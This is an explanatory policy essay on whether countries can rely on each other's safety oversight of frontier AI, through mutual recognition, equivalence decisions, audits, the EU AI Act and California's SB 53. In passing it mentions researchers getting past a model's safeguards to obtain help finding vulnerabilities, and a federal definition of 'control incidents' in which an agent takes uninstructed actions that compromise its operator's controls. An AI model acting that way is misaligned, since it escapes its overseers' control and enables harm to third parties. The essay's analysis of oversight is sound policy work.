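# Mutual recognition and equivalence decisions for AI safety oversight across borders

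## What does it mean for one country to accept another's safety oversight?

Mutual recognition agreements and equivalence decisions are legal arrangements that let one country rely on another's safety checks instead of repeating them. Governments use them for telecoms equipment, medicine factories, share offerings and transfers of personal data. A newer question is whether they could also work for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A few companies build these models and people in most countries use them, so governments have to decide how far to trust checks done in other countries.

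Claude Fable 5, a model from the US company Anthropic, went on general release in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government responded with export controls that forced Anthropic to suspend the model worldwide. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), the controls lasted 19 days. Fable came back with a new classifier, a small AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the classifier.

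Anthropic offers the same underlying model, with looser safeguards, to approved organisations under the name Mythos. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which like CAISI is a government body that tests advanced models, reportedly had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, although similar American organisations did. Kelly (2026) noted in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was a first for an Anthropic model. In October the US administration reportedly dropped a request that developers keep unreleased models from AISI (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

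Each country where people use Fable could want something different. Britain might want its own measurement of how much the model helps a hacker. Another government might ask for an outside audit of how well Anthropic guards the model against theft, and a third might ask for prompt reports when something goes wrong. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI in September 2026. Governments could each run their own tests, or some could accept the work of others.

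### Home, host and the people who do the checking

The home regulator is the authority in the country where the developer is based. A host regulator is the authority in a country where people buy or use the developer's model. For Fable, the United States is home and Britain is one of many hosts. By default, a host applies its own rules to foreign firms much as it does to local ones, whatever the home regulator has already done. IOSCO (2015), the international organisation of securities regulators, calls this national treatment.

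Conformity assessment is the general term for testing, inspection or certification that shows whether something meets stated requirements. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, uses an international definition that covers products, processes, systems, people and organisations. Government agencies do some of this work and private companies do much of the rest, so the assessors need to be checked too. Through accreditation, a national body attests that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do a particular kind of assessment. Accreditation bodies themselves follow an international standard.

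An audit covers more than a product test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need deep, secure access to non-public information, and they examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. No body yet checks the auditors themselves, and the paper recommends that the field set up an accreditation programme for them.

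### Four things a host can accept

A host can rely on foreign work to very different degrees. The table puts four of them in rising order of trust.

| What the host accepts | Whose rules count | Who judges whether the developer meets them |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign test result | The host's | The host regulator |
| A foreign body's certificate | The host's | An approved body in the home country |
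| Compliance with equivalent foreign rules | The home country's | Either regulator, depending on the terms |
| A foreign regulator's continuing supervision | The home country's | The home regulator, for as long as the model is in use |

When a host country accepts a **foreign test result**, it treats the result as evidence and draws its own conclusion. Patent offices already do this when one office uses another's search to speed up its own examination. *Mutual recognition*, by New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE), counts such arrangements as a form of recognition, though the domestic regulator still makes the final decision under its own law.

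A British regulator could use CAISI's test of the Fable classifier in this way, but it would still have to ask which version CAISI tested and against which attacks. Anthropic's figure, that the classifier blocks the technique in "over 99% of cases", covers only the jailbreak Amazon reported, so a regulator would learn little from it about other jailbreaks or about biological weapons. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that red-teaming, adversarial tests and benchmarks follow no standard method, which makes their results hard to verify or reproduce.

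A mutual recognition agreement (MRA) is a treaty under which each party accepts the other's tests, inspections or certificates, usually as showing that products meet the importing party's rules. The European Commission's *EU launches tool to help exporters seize benefits of Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2023) gives the example of an EU exporter whose goods a European body has tested against Canadian requirements. The goods enter Canada without a second test by a Canadian body.

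*The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) stresses that the importing country keeps its own safety objectives and assessment procedures. It recognises only that particular foreign bodies are technically competent and know its requirements, so it checks those bodies instead of each product. Mutual recognition agreements usually include a list of authorised bodies and a joint committee for disputes, according to EUR-Lex's *Mutual recognition agreements*. Under World Trade Organization rules, these bodies should have "adequate and enduring technical competence". Accreditation is one way to show it, as *The World Trade Organization’s Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, from the laboratory accreditation association ILAC, notes.

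An American auditor would certify Fable against British or Japanese requirements. This would work only if Britain or Japan had written requirements precise enough for a foreign auditor to apply.

A host country can let a foreign developer follow its home country's rules if the host judges them equivalent to its own. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* already requires members to give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign product rules as equivalent, provided they are satisfied that those rules "adequately fulfil the objectives" of their own. The agreement covers goods and not services, as the WTO's *Technical Barriers to Trade* (2014) explains, so it may not apply to a model that customers use over the internet.

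Financial regulators have a version of this called substituted compliance, which lets a firm meet a host country's duty by obeying a comparable rule of its home country. Since 2008, a company that lawfully offers securities in Australia has been able to offer them in New Zealand with the same disclosure document, and vice versa. IOSCO reports that by November 2013 companies had made 1,035 offers from Australia into New Zealand and 80 in the opposite direction.

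A host country does most of its work before it accepts another country's oversight. IOSCO describes regulators who first name the outcomes they care about, then choose measures for them, gather material on the foreign regime and evaluate it. Many judge the results instead of comparing the two rulebooks line by line. Suppose a host requires reports of serious AI incidents within one week and the home country allows two. The home rule would fail a line-by-line comparison. Under an outcome test, the host would ask whether the later report still leaves it time to act, and for a fast cyberattack it might well not. After accepting the home country's oversight, the host can still check that a firm obeys its home rules, and it can attach conditions. Australia, for instance, exempts some foreign financial firms from its licence, but they may serve only wholesale clients and must accept the jurisdiction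 of Australian courts.

When a host country accepts a foreign regulator's continuing supervision of a firm, it largely stops examining the firm itself. Instead, it examines whether the foreign regulator inspects, enforces and passes on bad news. In the shared stock market of Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru, for example, issuers and brokers remain under the supervision of their home authority, while the four regulators exchange information and sit on a common committee.

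If Britain relied on American supervision of Fable, it would depend on the US government to notice a new jailbreak, get it fixed and tell the British government. In June the US government noticed one and acted quickly, but it cut off every user outside the United States while it did so.

Real arrangements mix these degrees. When the Australian regulator decides whether a foreign regime is equivalent, it may consider both the regime's rules and how the home authority monitors and enforces them. In AI oversight, a host could, for example, accept incident reports that the home regulator forwards but run its own cyber tests.

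### Recognition, harmonisation and who can walk away

Harmonisation means that countries adopt the same rules. Recognition lets their rules differ, and a country only has to trust the other's checks or results. In practice the two overlap. Correia de Brito and colleagues found just two cases in which countries broadly recognise each other's product rules, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, and both also rely on harmonised rules and shared institutions. Mutual recognition agreements (MRAs) are far more common, with more than 130 worldwide by their count, because they don't require countries to agree on the rules.

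Governments have so far approached recognition of AI safety oversight through common methods. Several AI safety institutes formed an international network in 2024, partly to promote mutual recognition of national risk assessments, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026). Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to work on interoperable security standards "to enable recognition", in the words of the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), but neither country has committed to accepting the other's findings.

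Recognition can come by treaty or by a government's own decision. Two governments negotiate an MRA, both take on duties, and neither can quietly rewrite the terms. An equivalence decision is one government's own finding that another's rules and supervision achieve the same result, so that compliance there counts at home. The government that made the finding can also withdraw it. The best-known example is the adequacy decision of EU data-protection law, which lets personal data flow to a country whose protection is "essentially equivalent". (Usage is not tidy. IOSCO's 2015 report discusses substituted compliance under recognition, while a later report by IOSCO mentions it under national treatment.)

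Some securities regulators told IOSCO that they prefer mutual recognition because it gives the other side a reason to reciprocate. That argument is weaker in AI. A country with no frontier developer gains little if the United States recognises its oversight, since it has no models to export there. For most host countries, a unilateral decision that they can revoke looks like the more natural tool.

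### What there is to accept

Oversight of a frontier model has several parts, and some are easier for another country to accept than others. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed in November, gives a reasonable list: evaluation, risk management, incident reporting and independent evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed it, but the US government did not. The signatories promise compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", wording that allows recognition but does not commit anyone to it.

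Most of the other parts depend on the safety framework, a developer's written account of the severe risks it tests for, its thresholds and its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows one in use. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, which put it over one threshold. It judged that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon, which kept it under the next. Anthropic held this view "with some uncertainty". A host that accepted it would be accepting a judgment as well as measurements, and another regulator might classify the model differently based on the same results.

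Model evaluations supply the evidence for such judgments. For this model, they included a set of cyber tests and outside testing by METR, an independent evaluator whose findings on automated AI research were consistent with Anthropic's. Security controls protect the model from theft and limit what it can do inside the company. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) ranges from the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to the monitoring of internal use. A host can repeat some evaluations remotely if it has access to the model, but it can hardly inspect security controls without the cooperation of the developer and probably the home government.

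Authorities use incident reports to learn what went wrong after the tests. A US government task force announced in October 2026 that developers must report security incidents with their models. Audits check whether the other evidence is true, but audits that can do this are scarce. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance and put the best current practice at the lowest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. A foreign audit certificate today would therefore depend heavily on what the developer chose to tell the auditor.

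### Why a toaster is easier

A laboratory's test of one toaster holds for every identical toaster until the manufacturer changes the design. Fable went through four versions in about five months. The original appeared in June and returned with a new classifier on 1 July, followed by version 5.1 on 1 September and version 5.2 on 9 November, the date on Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

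The changes affected a central part of what a regulator would have tested. The June export controls followed a technique that got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 had stronger cyber abilities, and its safeguards deliberately allowed all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. There may be good reasons for that, since defenders need to find flaws too. But a host that had accepted a July certificate for the safeguards would have been relying on a document about a different product. A certificate for Fable would never have covered Mythos, although the underlying model is the same.

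Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading "within days or weeks" as developers adjust the model or the software around it, or as users change their behaviour. They propose that every finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically if any of those assumptions fails. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as company governance, at intervals, look again after each major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for the parts that change fastest.

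A host country needs someone to tell it when a certificate has lapsed, and the home regulator or its auditors are the most likely to know. A host that starts by accepting certificates may therefore come to depend on foreign supervision, which requires the most trust, sooner than it intended.

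## Would recognition cut compliance costs without lowering safety?

A host country that relies on foreign supervision gives up some control in the hope of making compliance cheaper and faster. For ordinary goods, recognition does save money. *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation?* (Cernat, 2022) describes a survey of more than 8,000 EU exporters, who reported over 2,300 problems with conformity assessment abroad. In more than 90% of these cases, the firms wholly or partly blamed the procedure rather than the technical standard. One Lithuanian exporter of metal products estimated that certification abroad, which involved shipping samples and using local intermediaries, could cost up to 33% of the value of the goods.

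Much of the cost of a test is fixed, so avoiding a second test matters most to small exporters and in small markets. According to Cernat, the average small or medium-sized EU exporter sold less than €1 million abroad in 2020, compared with more than €25 million for the average larger firm. Exporters surveyed by the European Commission in 2022 used the EU's agreements with Australia, Canada and New Zealand about as often as those with Japan and the United States, although the first three markets are much smaller.

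Frontier AI developers are few and well funded, so a test fee will rarely keep them out of a large market. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what a frontier AI audit costs, so it is hard to say how much money recognition would save. The argument about small markets may apply better to frontier AI. A small country that insists on its own audit of Fable could get each version late, and Anthropic might replace that version before the audit is finished.

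Qualified evaluators are probably scarcer than money. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, says there are few of them. He imagines a developer's compliance team preparing five different packages because every jurisdiction has its own template. If five regulators each want their own evaluation, they will compete for many of the same evaluators, and each may get a hurried job. With recognition, those evaluators could do one thorough audit. Countries with no evaluators would gain a minimum safeguard, since a foreign developer would have passed at least one serious audit before selling there. Christoph adds that this reasoning fits countries that import AI better than those that hope to build it, which may want to train their own evaluators even if that costs more.

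Some of the saving requires little trust between regulators. Christoph proposes a standard summary for every evaluation, covering the version tested, the evaluators' access, their methods for drawing out dangerous abilities, the statistical tests they used and the hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo could then read an evaluation done for Brussels and decide whether it met Japan's own threshold. Even this lowest degree of reliance would spare evaluators some repetition.

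### What trade economists have measured

Economists have studied MRAs mainly through their effect on trade. In *Regionalism in standards*, Chen and Mattoo (2008) examined whether agreements on standards increase trade between the partners, and whether they do so at the expense of other countries. They recorded which industries and countries each agreement covered, which earlier researchers had only approximated.

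The estimates below come from the working-paper version, Chen and Mattoo (2004), which uses more than four million observations of manufacturing trade among 42 countries from 1986 to 2001. For each industry, Chen and Mattoo compared trade between pairs of countries over time and looked for a change when an agreement took effect. They controlled for anything that affected the exporting or importing industry in a given year, such as output or demand, and for lasting features of each pair, such as distance.

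The results depend heavily on rules of origin, which determine whether a product made outside the partner countries qualifies under the agreement. The EU's agreements with Australia and New Zealand had restrictive rules of origin, while those with the United States and Canada did not.

| Type of agreement | Trade between partners | Partners' imports from other countries |
|---|---|---|
| MRA open to products from anywhere | up about 89% | up about 118% |
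| MRA with restrictive rules of origin | up more than tenfold | down 38% |
| One harmonisation directive | up 32% | up about 10% |

The tenfold increase looks absurd, and Chen and Mattoo suggest that the industries concerned had hardly any trade to begin with. The other figures are not robust either. When they allowed for pairs of countries that were growing closer in general, the gain from an open MRA fell to about 38% for the partners and 29% for outsiders, while the loss to outsiders from a restrictive MRA grew to about 51%. Cernat compiled published estimates from the final version of this study and two others, and gives a range of 15–40% for the increase in the value of exports, which seems a safer guide to the size of the effect.

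Chen and Mattoo also checked for reverse causation, in case governments were signing agreements in industries where trade was already booming. They found that agreements were more likely where trade had grown slowly, and correcting for this raised their estimate slightly.

Baller (2007), in *Trade effects of regional standards liberalization*, examined whether a firm exports to a country at all separately from how much it then sells there. She found that MRAs had a strong positive effect on both, but a much larger one on new exporters than on existing ones. This fits the idea that a test is mostly a fixed cost of entry. She also found that harmonisation had almost no effect on the partners but brought a large gain for rich countries outside the agreement.

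A more recent study, *Your assessment is welcome here* (Blyde, 2023), used a cleaner comparison. In September 2010, Mexico began accepting Canadian and American certificates for three of its safety standards for electrical and electronic products. Blyde estimated that exports of the covered products rose by around 23%. According to *Barriers or Enablers?*, a report from the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), Blyde compared covered products with similar uncovered ones, Canada and the United States with other exporters, and the years before the change with the years after. A general boom in electronics or in North American trade would therefore not produce the result. The effect was not statistically significant in 2011, so traders apparently took about a year to respond.

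Poorer countries fared worse than rich ones when an agreement excluded them. Chen and Mattoo estimate that a mutual recognition agreement with restrictive rules of origin cut exports from excluded developing countries by 39% and from excluded rich countries by 28%. When the agreement was open, developing countries gained more than rich ones. The gap between excluded countries was wider under harmonisation, which raised exports from rich ones by 34% and cut exports from developing ones by 16%, probably because firms in developing countries found stricter standards harder to meet.

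An AI arrangement could have the same effect. If the only foreign audits Britain accepted were American audits of American developers, a developer in a country without a recognised regulator would need a separate British audit, and might have to wait longest for it because evaluators are scarce. Britain could reduce this disadvantage by letting any developer apply to a recognised auditor, wherever the developer is based.

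None of these studies set out to measure safety. An increase in trade after an MRA shows that the agreement removed an obstacle, but the obstacle might have been a useless second test or a useful one. To find out which, a researcher would have to compare accidents or recalls before and after recognition.

### Drifting towards the laxest regulator

In a later article on the planned EU–US trade deal, Mattoo says that mutual recognition in effect harmonises standards downward. Firms can choose whichever recognised standard costs least to meet, so the least demanding one becomes the standard for the whole group. He sees this as an advantage because it makes trade cheaper. He suggests that when two governments harmonise, they should start from the less strict standard and raise it only if credible evidence shows that it is inadequate.

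The same mechanism is the main objection to recognising foreign AI safety rules. In Chen and Mattoo's model, buyers cannot see how safe a product is, so no firm voluntarily exceeds the required standard. Buyers of an AI model have much the same trouble judging its security or potential for misuse. Unlike the owner of a faulty toaster, they may not even care, because the harm can fall on someone else. The victim of a cyberattack, for example, may never have bought the model the attacker used.

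The risk to safety depends on what the host recognises. Under an ordinary MRA, like most of those in Chen and Mattoo's data, the host accepts foreign audits against its own rules, so a developer could gain from a lenient auditor but not from lenient foreign rules. The risk grows when a host accepts foreign rules as equivalent, because it also accepts any weaknesses in them.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* lists avoiding "regulatory venue shopping" as one purpose of making countries' rules more consistent. A frontier developer could shop for lenient rules without moving its researchers or data centres. If a host country accepted audits from any recognised country, the developer could commission one in the most lenient. If recognition depended on where a company was registered, setting up a subsidiary in that lenient country might be enough.

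Rules of origin can stop developers from choosing a country with a more lenient regulator, although such rules do damage in ordinary trade. A host could accept the home country's oversight only for developers that train their models and make their main safety decisions there. Anthropic could then use American oversight but not that of a third country with a more lenient regulator. Developers from unrecognised countries should still be able to apply to the host directly, or the rule would shut them out as well.

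There is little evidence on how often firms would move. Chen and Mattoo measured trade flows, not relocation. The history of the EU is partial evidence against a fall in standards. Chen and Mattoo cite research by the political scientist David Vogel showing that common European standards tended towards the stricter end, because the richest and most powerful members had strict rules and pressed for them. Countries with very different standards also rarely agree to recognise each other's rules, which limits how far standards can fall.

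Domestic industry sometimes pushes standards up too. According to the IDB, Central American governments first proposed simple mutual recognition of health certificates for processed food. Many companies objected that foreign rivals would enter the market without meeting the specifications local producers had to follow. The governments then agreed on common minimum requirements, and the scheme has been in force since 2012. Most countries have no frontier AI developer to complain about unfair competition from abroad, so pressure for minimum requirements would have to come from somewhere else.

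### One audit or five?

Even when regulators are equally strict, recognition means fewer separate audits of the same model. If the recognised audit misses a hazard, every country that relied on it misses the hazard too. A simple calculation, using illustrative numbers rather than measured error rates, shows when this matters.

Suppose a model has one dangerous ability, and a typical audit misses it with probability 0.2. Five countries each order an audit. If the audits are fully independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,100. A single audit is unlikely to have a miss rate that low.

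Now suppose there is a 50% chance that all five audits share one blind spot, for instance because they use the same benchmark or rely on the same incomplete account from the developer. If they do, the five audits are no better than one, and they all miss the ability with probability 0.2. The overall chance of a miss is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.00032, or about 0.10. One deeper audit that misses the ability with probability 0.05 would do better than the five shallow ones.

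| Arrangement | Chance that nobody finds the hazard |
|---|---|
| Five shallow audits, fully independent | 0.00032 |
| Five shallow audits, 50% chance of a shared blind spot | about 0.10 |
| One deeper audit | 0.05 |
| One deeper and one shallow audit, 50% chance of a shared blind spot | 0.03 |

With these miss rates, the deeper audit is better whenever the chance of a shared blind spot is above about 25%. Nobody knows the true chance, but it could well be high. Auditors use a small set of methods, and at the level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues consider typical today, they depend on what the developer tells them.

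The example assumes that five shallow audits take about as much skilled work as one deep one, and that the extra work cuts the miss rate from 0.2 to 0.05. The result depends heavily on the second assumption, and a deeper audit gains little if the developer withholds crucial information or if no known test would reveal the hazard. The example also ignores false alarms and assumes that the model stays the same during the audit, which is optimistic for something like Fable.

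The 0.00032 figure also holds only if one auditor's discovery protects every country. If the five countries kept their findings to themselves, each would have a 0.2 chance of missing the hazard, and on average one of the five would miss it. With fully independent audits, the chance that at least one country missed it would be about 67%, and an attacker could use the model there to strike anywhere. National audits therefore give much less protection than 0.00032 suggests unless regulators share what they find. With one recognised deep audit, the average number of exposed countries falls from one to 0.25, but a failure exposes all five at once.

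Finally, the home regulator has to act on the audit and pass on bad results. If there were more than about a 5% chance that it failed to do so, the deeper audit would lose its advantage over five shallow ones with a 50% chance of a shared blind spot. Other countries may well have reason to distrust a regulator that much if it oversees a national champion.

A reasonable compromise, shown in the last row of the table, is for the host to accept the expensive audit and add one cheap check of its own. If the two are independent, the probability that both miss the hazard is 0.01. If they share a blind spot, the cheap check adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.05. The average of the two cases is 0.03. The host should therefore choose a check that differs as much as possible from the first audit, using different methods and preferably different people.

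The common testing methods now being pushed for would make AI safety institutes' results easier to compare, but would also make the institutes more likely to miss the same things. Christoph proposes standardising how evaluators report their results while leaving them free to choose their methods. That seems right, at least while nobody knows which methods work best.

### Can a host raise foreign standards by attaching conditions?

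Supporters of recognition answer the worry about lax regimes by arguing that recognition may raise standards, because a host can refuse to recognise a country until it improves its rules. Japan's experience with data protection gives this some support.

In January 2019 the European Commission adopted an adequacy decision for Japan. Japanese law had gaps by European standards, so Japan's data-protection authority issued binding Supplementary Rules for data from the EU. The rules treat information about sex life, sexual orientation or trade-union membership as sensitive. They also give people rights over data that a company plans to delete within six months, which Japanese law then exempted, and tighten the conditions for sending European data on to a third country.

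The condition required Japanese companies to give European data extra protection, to which their Japanese customers were not entitled. Japan's parliament amended the general law in 2020 and ended the six-month exemption for everyone from April 2022. The European decision may have contributed to this change, but its influence is hard to judge because Japan had already scheduled a review of its law.

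A company can keep European records under separate rules, but many AI safeguards don't work if they cover only one country's users. Suppose the United States required Anthropic to apply stricter cyber safeguards to British users in return for British recognition. A criminal in another country could still use the looser version to attack a British hospital, and a thief who stole the model's weights would have the whole model, whatever safeguards applied to British users. A condition helps against misuse and theft only if it changes how the developer protects the model everywhere. A limited condition like Japan's would suit more local matters, such as how quickly the developer reports an incident to the British authorities.

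Bargaining power also matters, but even the EU, a very large market offering privileged access to much smaller economies, got results slowly. It offers neighbouring countries a deeper kind of MRA, but only in sectors where they have first aligned their rules and assessment procedures with its own. A 2016 OECD study by Correia de Brito and colleagues found that most of the EU's association agreements with its neighbours included plans for such deals, but that the EU had concluded only one under these agreements, with Israel, on manufacturing practice for medicines.

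The United States, home to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, may be the country that has to improve its oversight of frontier AI. A host that withheld recognition would make it more expensive to offer a model there, but its own businesses and hospitals would also wait longer for it. A small host has little leverage alone. A group of hosts asking for the same condition would have more, and the 21 governments that called for mandatory testing in September might be the start of such a group.

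Conditions can hurt third parties too. Mattoo describes how, in the late 1990s, the EU harmonised its limits on aflatoxin, a poison from mould, which led eight member states to tighten their own limits sharply. African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to Europe may have fallen by as much as $670 million. A demanding audit standard for AI could similarly burden developers in countries with few auditors, even if those developers had nothing to do with the original dispute.

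A condition for recognition can also apply to the inspectors. Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay wanted to accept each other's certificates of good manufacturing practice for medicines, but their agencies differed too much in capacity for simple mutual recognition. According to the IDB, inspectors from all four countries first took shared training courses based on international standards. The scheme came into force in 2009, and officials no longer had to travel to inspect factories in the other countries.

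Before it accepts American audits of Fable, a host could ask for similar measures, such as joint training, a minimum level of access to the model and a place on the audit team for one of its own evaluators. Unlike Japan's extra rules for European data, these measures would benefit every country that relied on the audit.

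## What do AI laws already allow?

A host needs a legal basis before it can accept foreign oversight. The EU's AI Act provides one, but only for a kind of assessment that frontier models don't undergo. California has a more practical clause for incident reports, but it covers US federal rules, not foreign ones.

### Foreign assessors under the EU AI Act

EU law leaves much product certification to notified bodies, organisations that a member state has designated to carry out third-party conformity assessment. Article 39 of the AI Act opens this work to bodies from countries outside the EU. The European Commission's *Article 39* page shows the text after the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, and marks no change to it.

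The body can qualify only if the EU has concluded an agreement with its home country, however competent the body is. It must also either meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance".

The arrangement would be an ordinary mutual recognition agreement. An American body would assess a system against the AI Act, so the equivalence test applies to the body, not to American AI law. Under the Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a notified body must be independent of the developer and its competitors, and must have liability insurance, confidentiality procedures and permanent access to qualified staff.

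The body must also be a legal entity under the law of a member state. A foreign body cannot meet that requirement, which is presumably why the article offers equivalence as an alternative. The same wording might let an American body rely on American insurance or secrecy rules, if these protect developers equally well. The explanation of the article, on the European Commission's *Recital 127* page, mentions only bodies that meet the Act's requirements. However, a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it.

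Article 39 leaves open who would approve an auditor outside the EU, who could object and who could remove it, so any agreement would have to settle these questions. A European body applies to an authority in its own member state. The Commission and the other member states then have two weeks to object if the body is accredited, or two months if it isn't. If doubts arise later, the Commission can investigate and, if the member state fails to act, suspend the body. An auditor in San Francisco has no member state to take its application or discipline it.

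Under Recital 127 of the AI Act, the Commission should "actively explore" international instruments and pursue mutual recognition agreements in particular. So far no EU agreement appears to cover AI systems as such. Existing agreements cover particular product sectors, so a Japanese laboratory permitted to certify radio equipment could not apply the AI Act on that basis alone.

### Few systems need an outside assessor

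Article 39 matters only where the law requires a notified body. The AI Act requires conformity assessment for high-risk systems, which it defines mostly by their use, such as hiring or border control. It lists eight areas of high-risk use, and in seven of them the developer assesses its own system.

The exception is biometrics, which includes facial recognition. Even there, a developer that fully applies published European standards can choose to assess itself. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority replaces the notified body, so a foreign assessor could not do the work.

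AI built into products that already need certification, such as lifts, follows the procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body. Foreign assessors would probably find most of their work on these products, but they would have to wait because the Omnibus moved many of the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

The Omnibus also added an equivalence test, but only between EU laws. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will relax the AI Act's duties for high-risk products because another EU product law offers equivalent or higher protection. The overall level of protection may not fall. A similar test, applied to each duty and to the overall level of protection, could also work for foreign rules.

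### Do EU rules shut out foreign test bodies?

American trade officials have long complained that EU product law shuts out foreign test bodies. Without a mutual recognition agreement, a laboratory in Ohio cannot become a notified body, even if it is as competent as one in Munich. The officials contrast this with American programmes that accredit European laboratories. The AI Act has the same rule, so the complaint applies to it as well.

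Defenders of the EU rule can answer that World Trade Organization law encourages but does not oblige members to admit foreign bodies on equal terms. A foreign company can also set up a European subsidiary and apply through it. A better argument for the rule is that an authority has to be able to demand an assessor's files and withdraw its designation, and both are easier when the assessor is subject to local law.

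The answer is fairly convincing for large certification companies, which can afford a European subsidiary, but less so for the small specialist groups that evaluate frontier models. The Act requires permanent technical, legal and scientific staff, so a registered address in the EU would not be enough. If the EU ever required notified bodies for frontier models, a strict rule on location could exclude some of the few evaluators able to do the work.

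### Foreign evidence and the AI Office

The Act covers Fable and other frontier models in a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. No notified body certifies them. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises their developers directly, so how much it can use foreign evidence matters more for these models than Article 39 does.

EU law already gives developers some room to use foreign evidence. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them for systemic risks, meaning severe risks on a European scale. They can show compliance by following the EU's Code of Practice, or they can propose "alternative adequate means" for the Commission to assess. In principle, Anthropic could propose an American testing process. The Commission's approval would apply only to Anthropic and would not recognize American oversight as equivalent to the EU's.

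The Code, published in July 2025, generally asks developers to bring in independent external evaluators. These evaluators must meet criteria for expertise, information security and confidentiality, but they need not be European. A test by METR, the American evaluator that examined Fable 5.1, could therefore already count as part of the evidence for Brussels, which would be the lowest degree of reliance.

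The AI Office can also run its own evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It may evaluate a model to check whether the developer complies with the Act only if the information it has already requested is insufficient. A thorough report from CAISI, handed over by Anthropic, could provide the missing information and make a European test unnecessary. But the Office can investigate systemic risks even when it has enough information, so a clean American report could not remove its right to run its own evaluation.

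*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) makes this power stronger than many outside evaluators could expect. The European Commission can demand the same access that the developer's employees have, including access to the model's weights, and can require the developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. These powers would suit a host's own check in addition to a foreign audit.

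The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation, but it must first consider any contracts they have had with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. An experienced American evaluator may well have had several. These contracts wouldn't automatically exclude the evaluator, but the rule could make the most knowledgeable candidates harder to appoint. The regulation's chapter on evaluations does not mention foreign regulators, so the Office has no set procedure for adopting or weighing their findings.

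Confidentiality is another difficulty. Article 78 of the Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if an arrangement protects it adequately. If CAISI sent the AI Office a sensitive report on a model's cyber abilities, and the Commission cited it in preliminary findings against the developer, the Commission would normally have to give the developer a copy with secrets blacked out. A few outside lawyers and experts can usually see unredacted files. Exceptions include one for confidential material from "other competent authorities". It is unclear whether a foreign agency counts as such an authority, and the US government would probably want to know before it shared anything.

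### How California defers to federal rules

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The law also lets a developer meet this duty by following a federal rule instead. In the copy of the statute at Counsel Stack, the procedure has five steps:

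1. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its standards for incident reporting must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal rule does not have to provide for reports to California.
2. A developer that wants to use the federal rule declares this to the Office of Emergency Services.
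3. California then treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it follows the federal rule.
4. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also violates California law.
5. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the state revokes the designation. The state must revoke it if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions.

This is a compact form of substituted compliance. The fourth step is especially useful for a host because California gives up its own reporting rule but keeps the power to punish, so a developer cannot escape punishment by choosing a federal rule that the federal government never enforces.

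California may never receive the reports, so it could struggle to find out that a developer has missed a federal deadline. The conditions for designation also cover only the content of the federal rule. The state doesn't have to check whether a federal agency reads the reports or acts on them, which is much of what financial regulators examine before deferring to each other.

California does not appear to have designated any federal rule yet, and until recently it had little to choose from. In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that they define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and those actions compromise the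 controls its operator put in place. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

California might be able to designate the practices, since it accepts guidance documents as well as binding rules. If it did, and Anthropic chose to follow them, the state could enforce voluntary federal guidance against Anthropic under state law.

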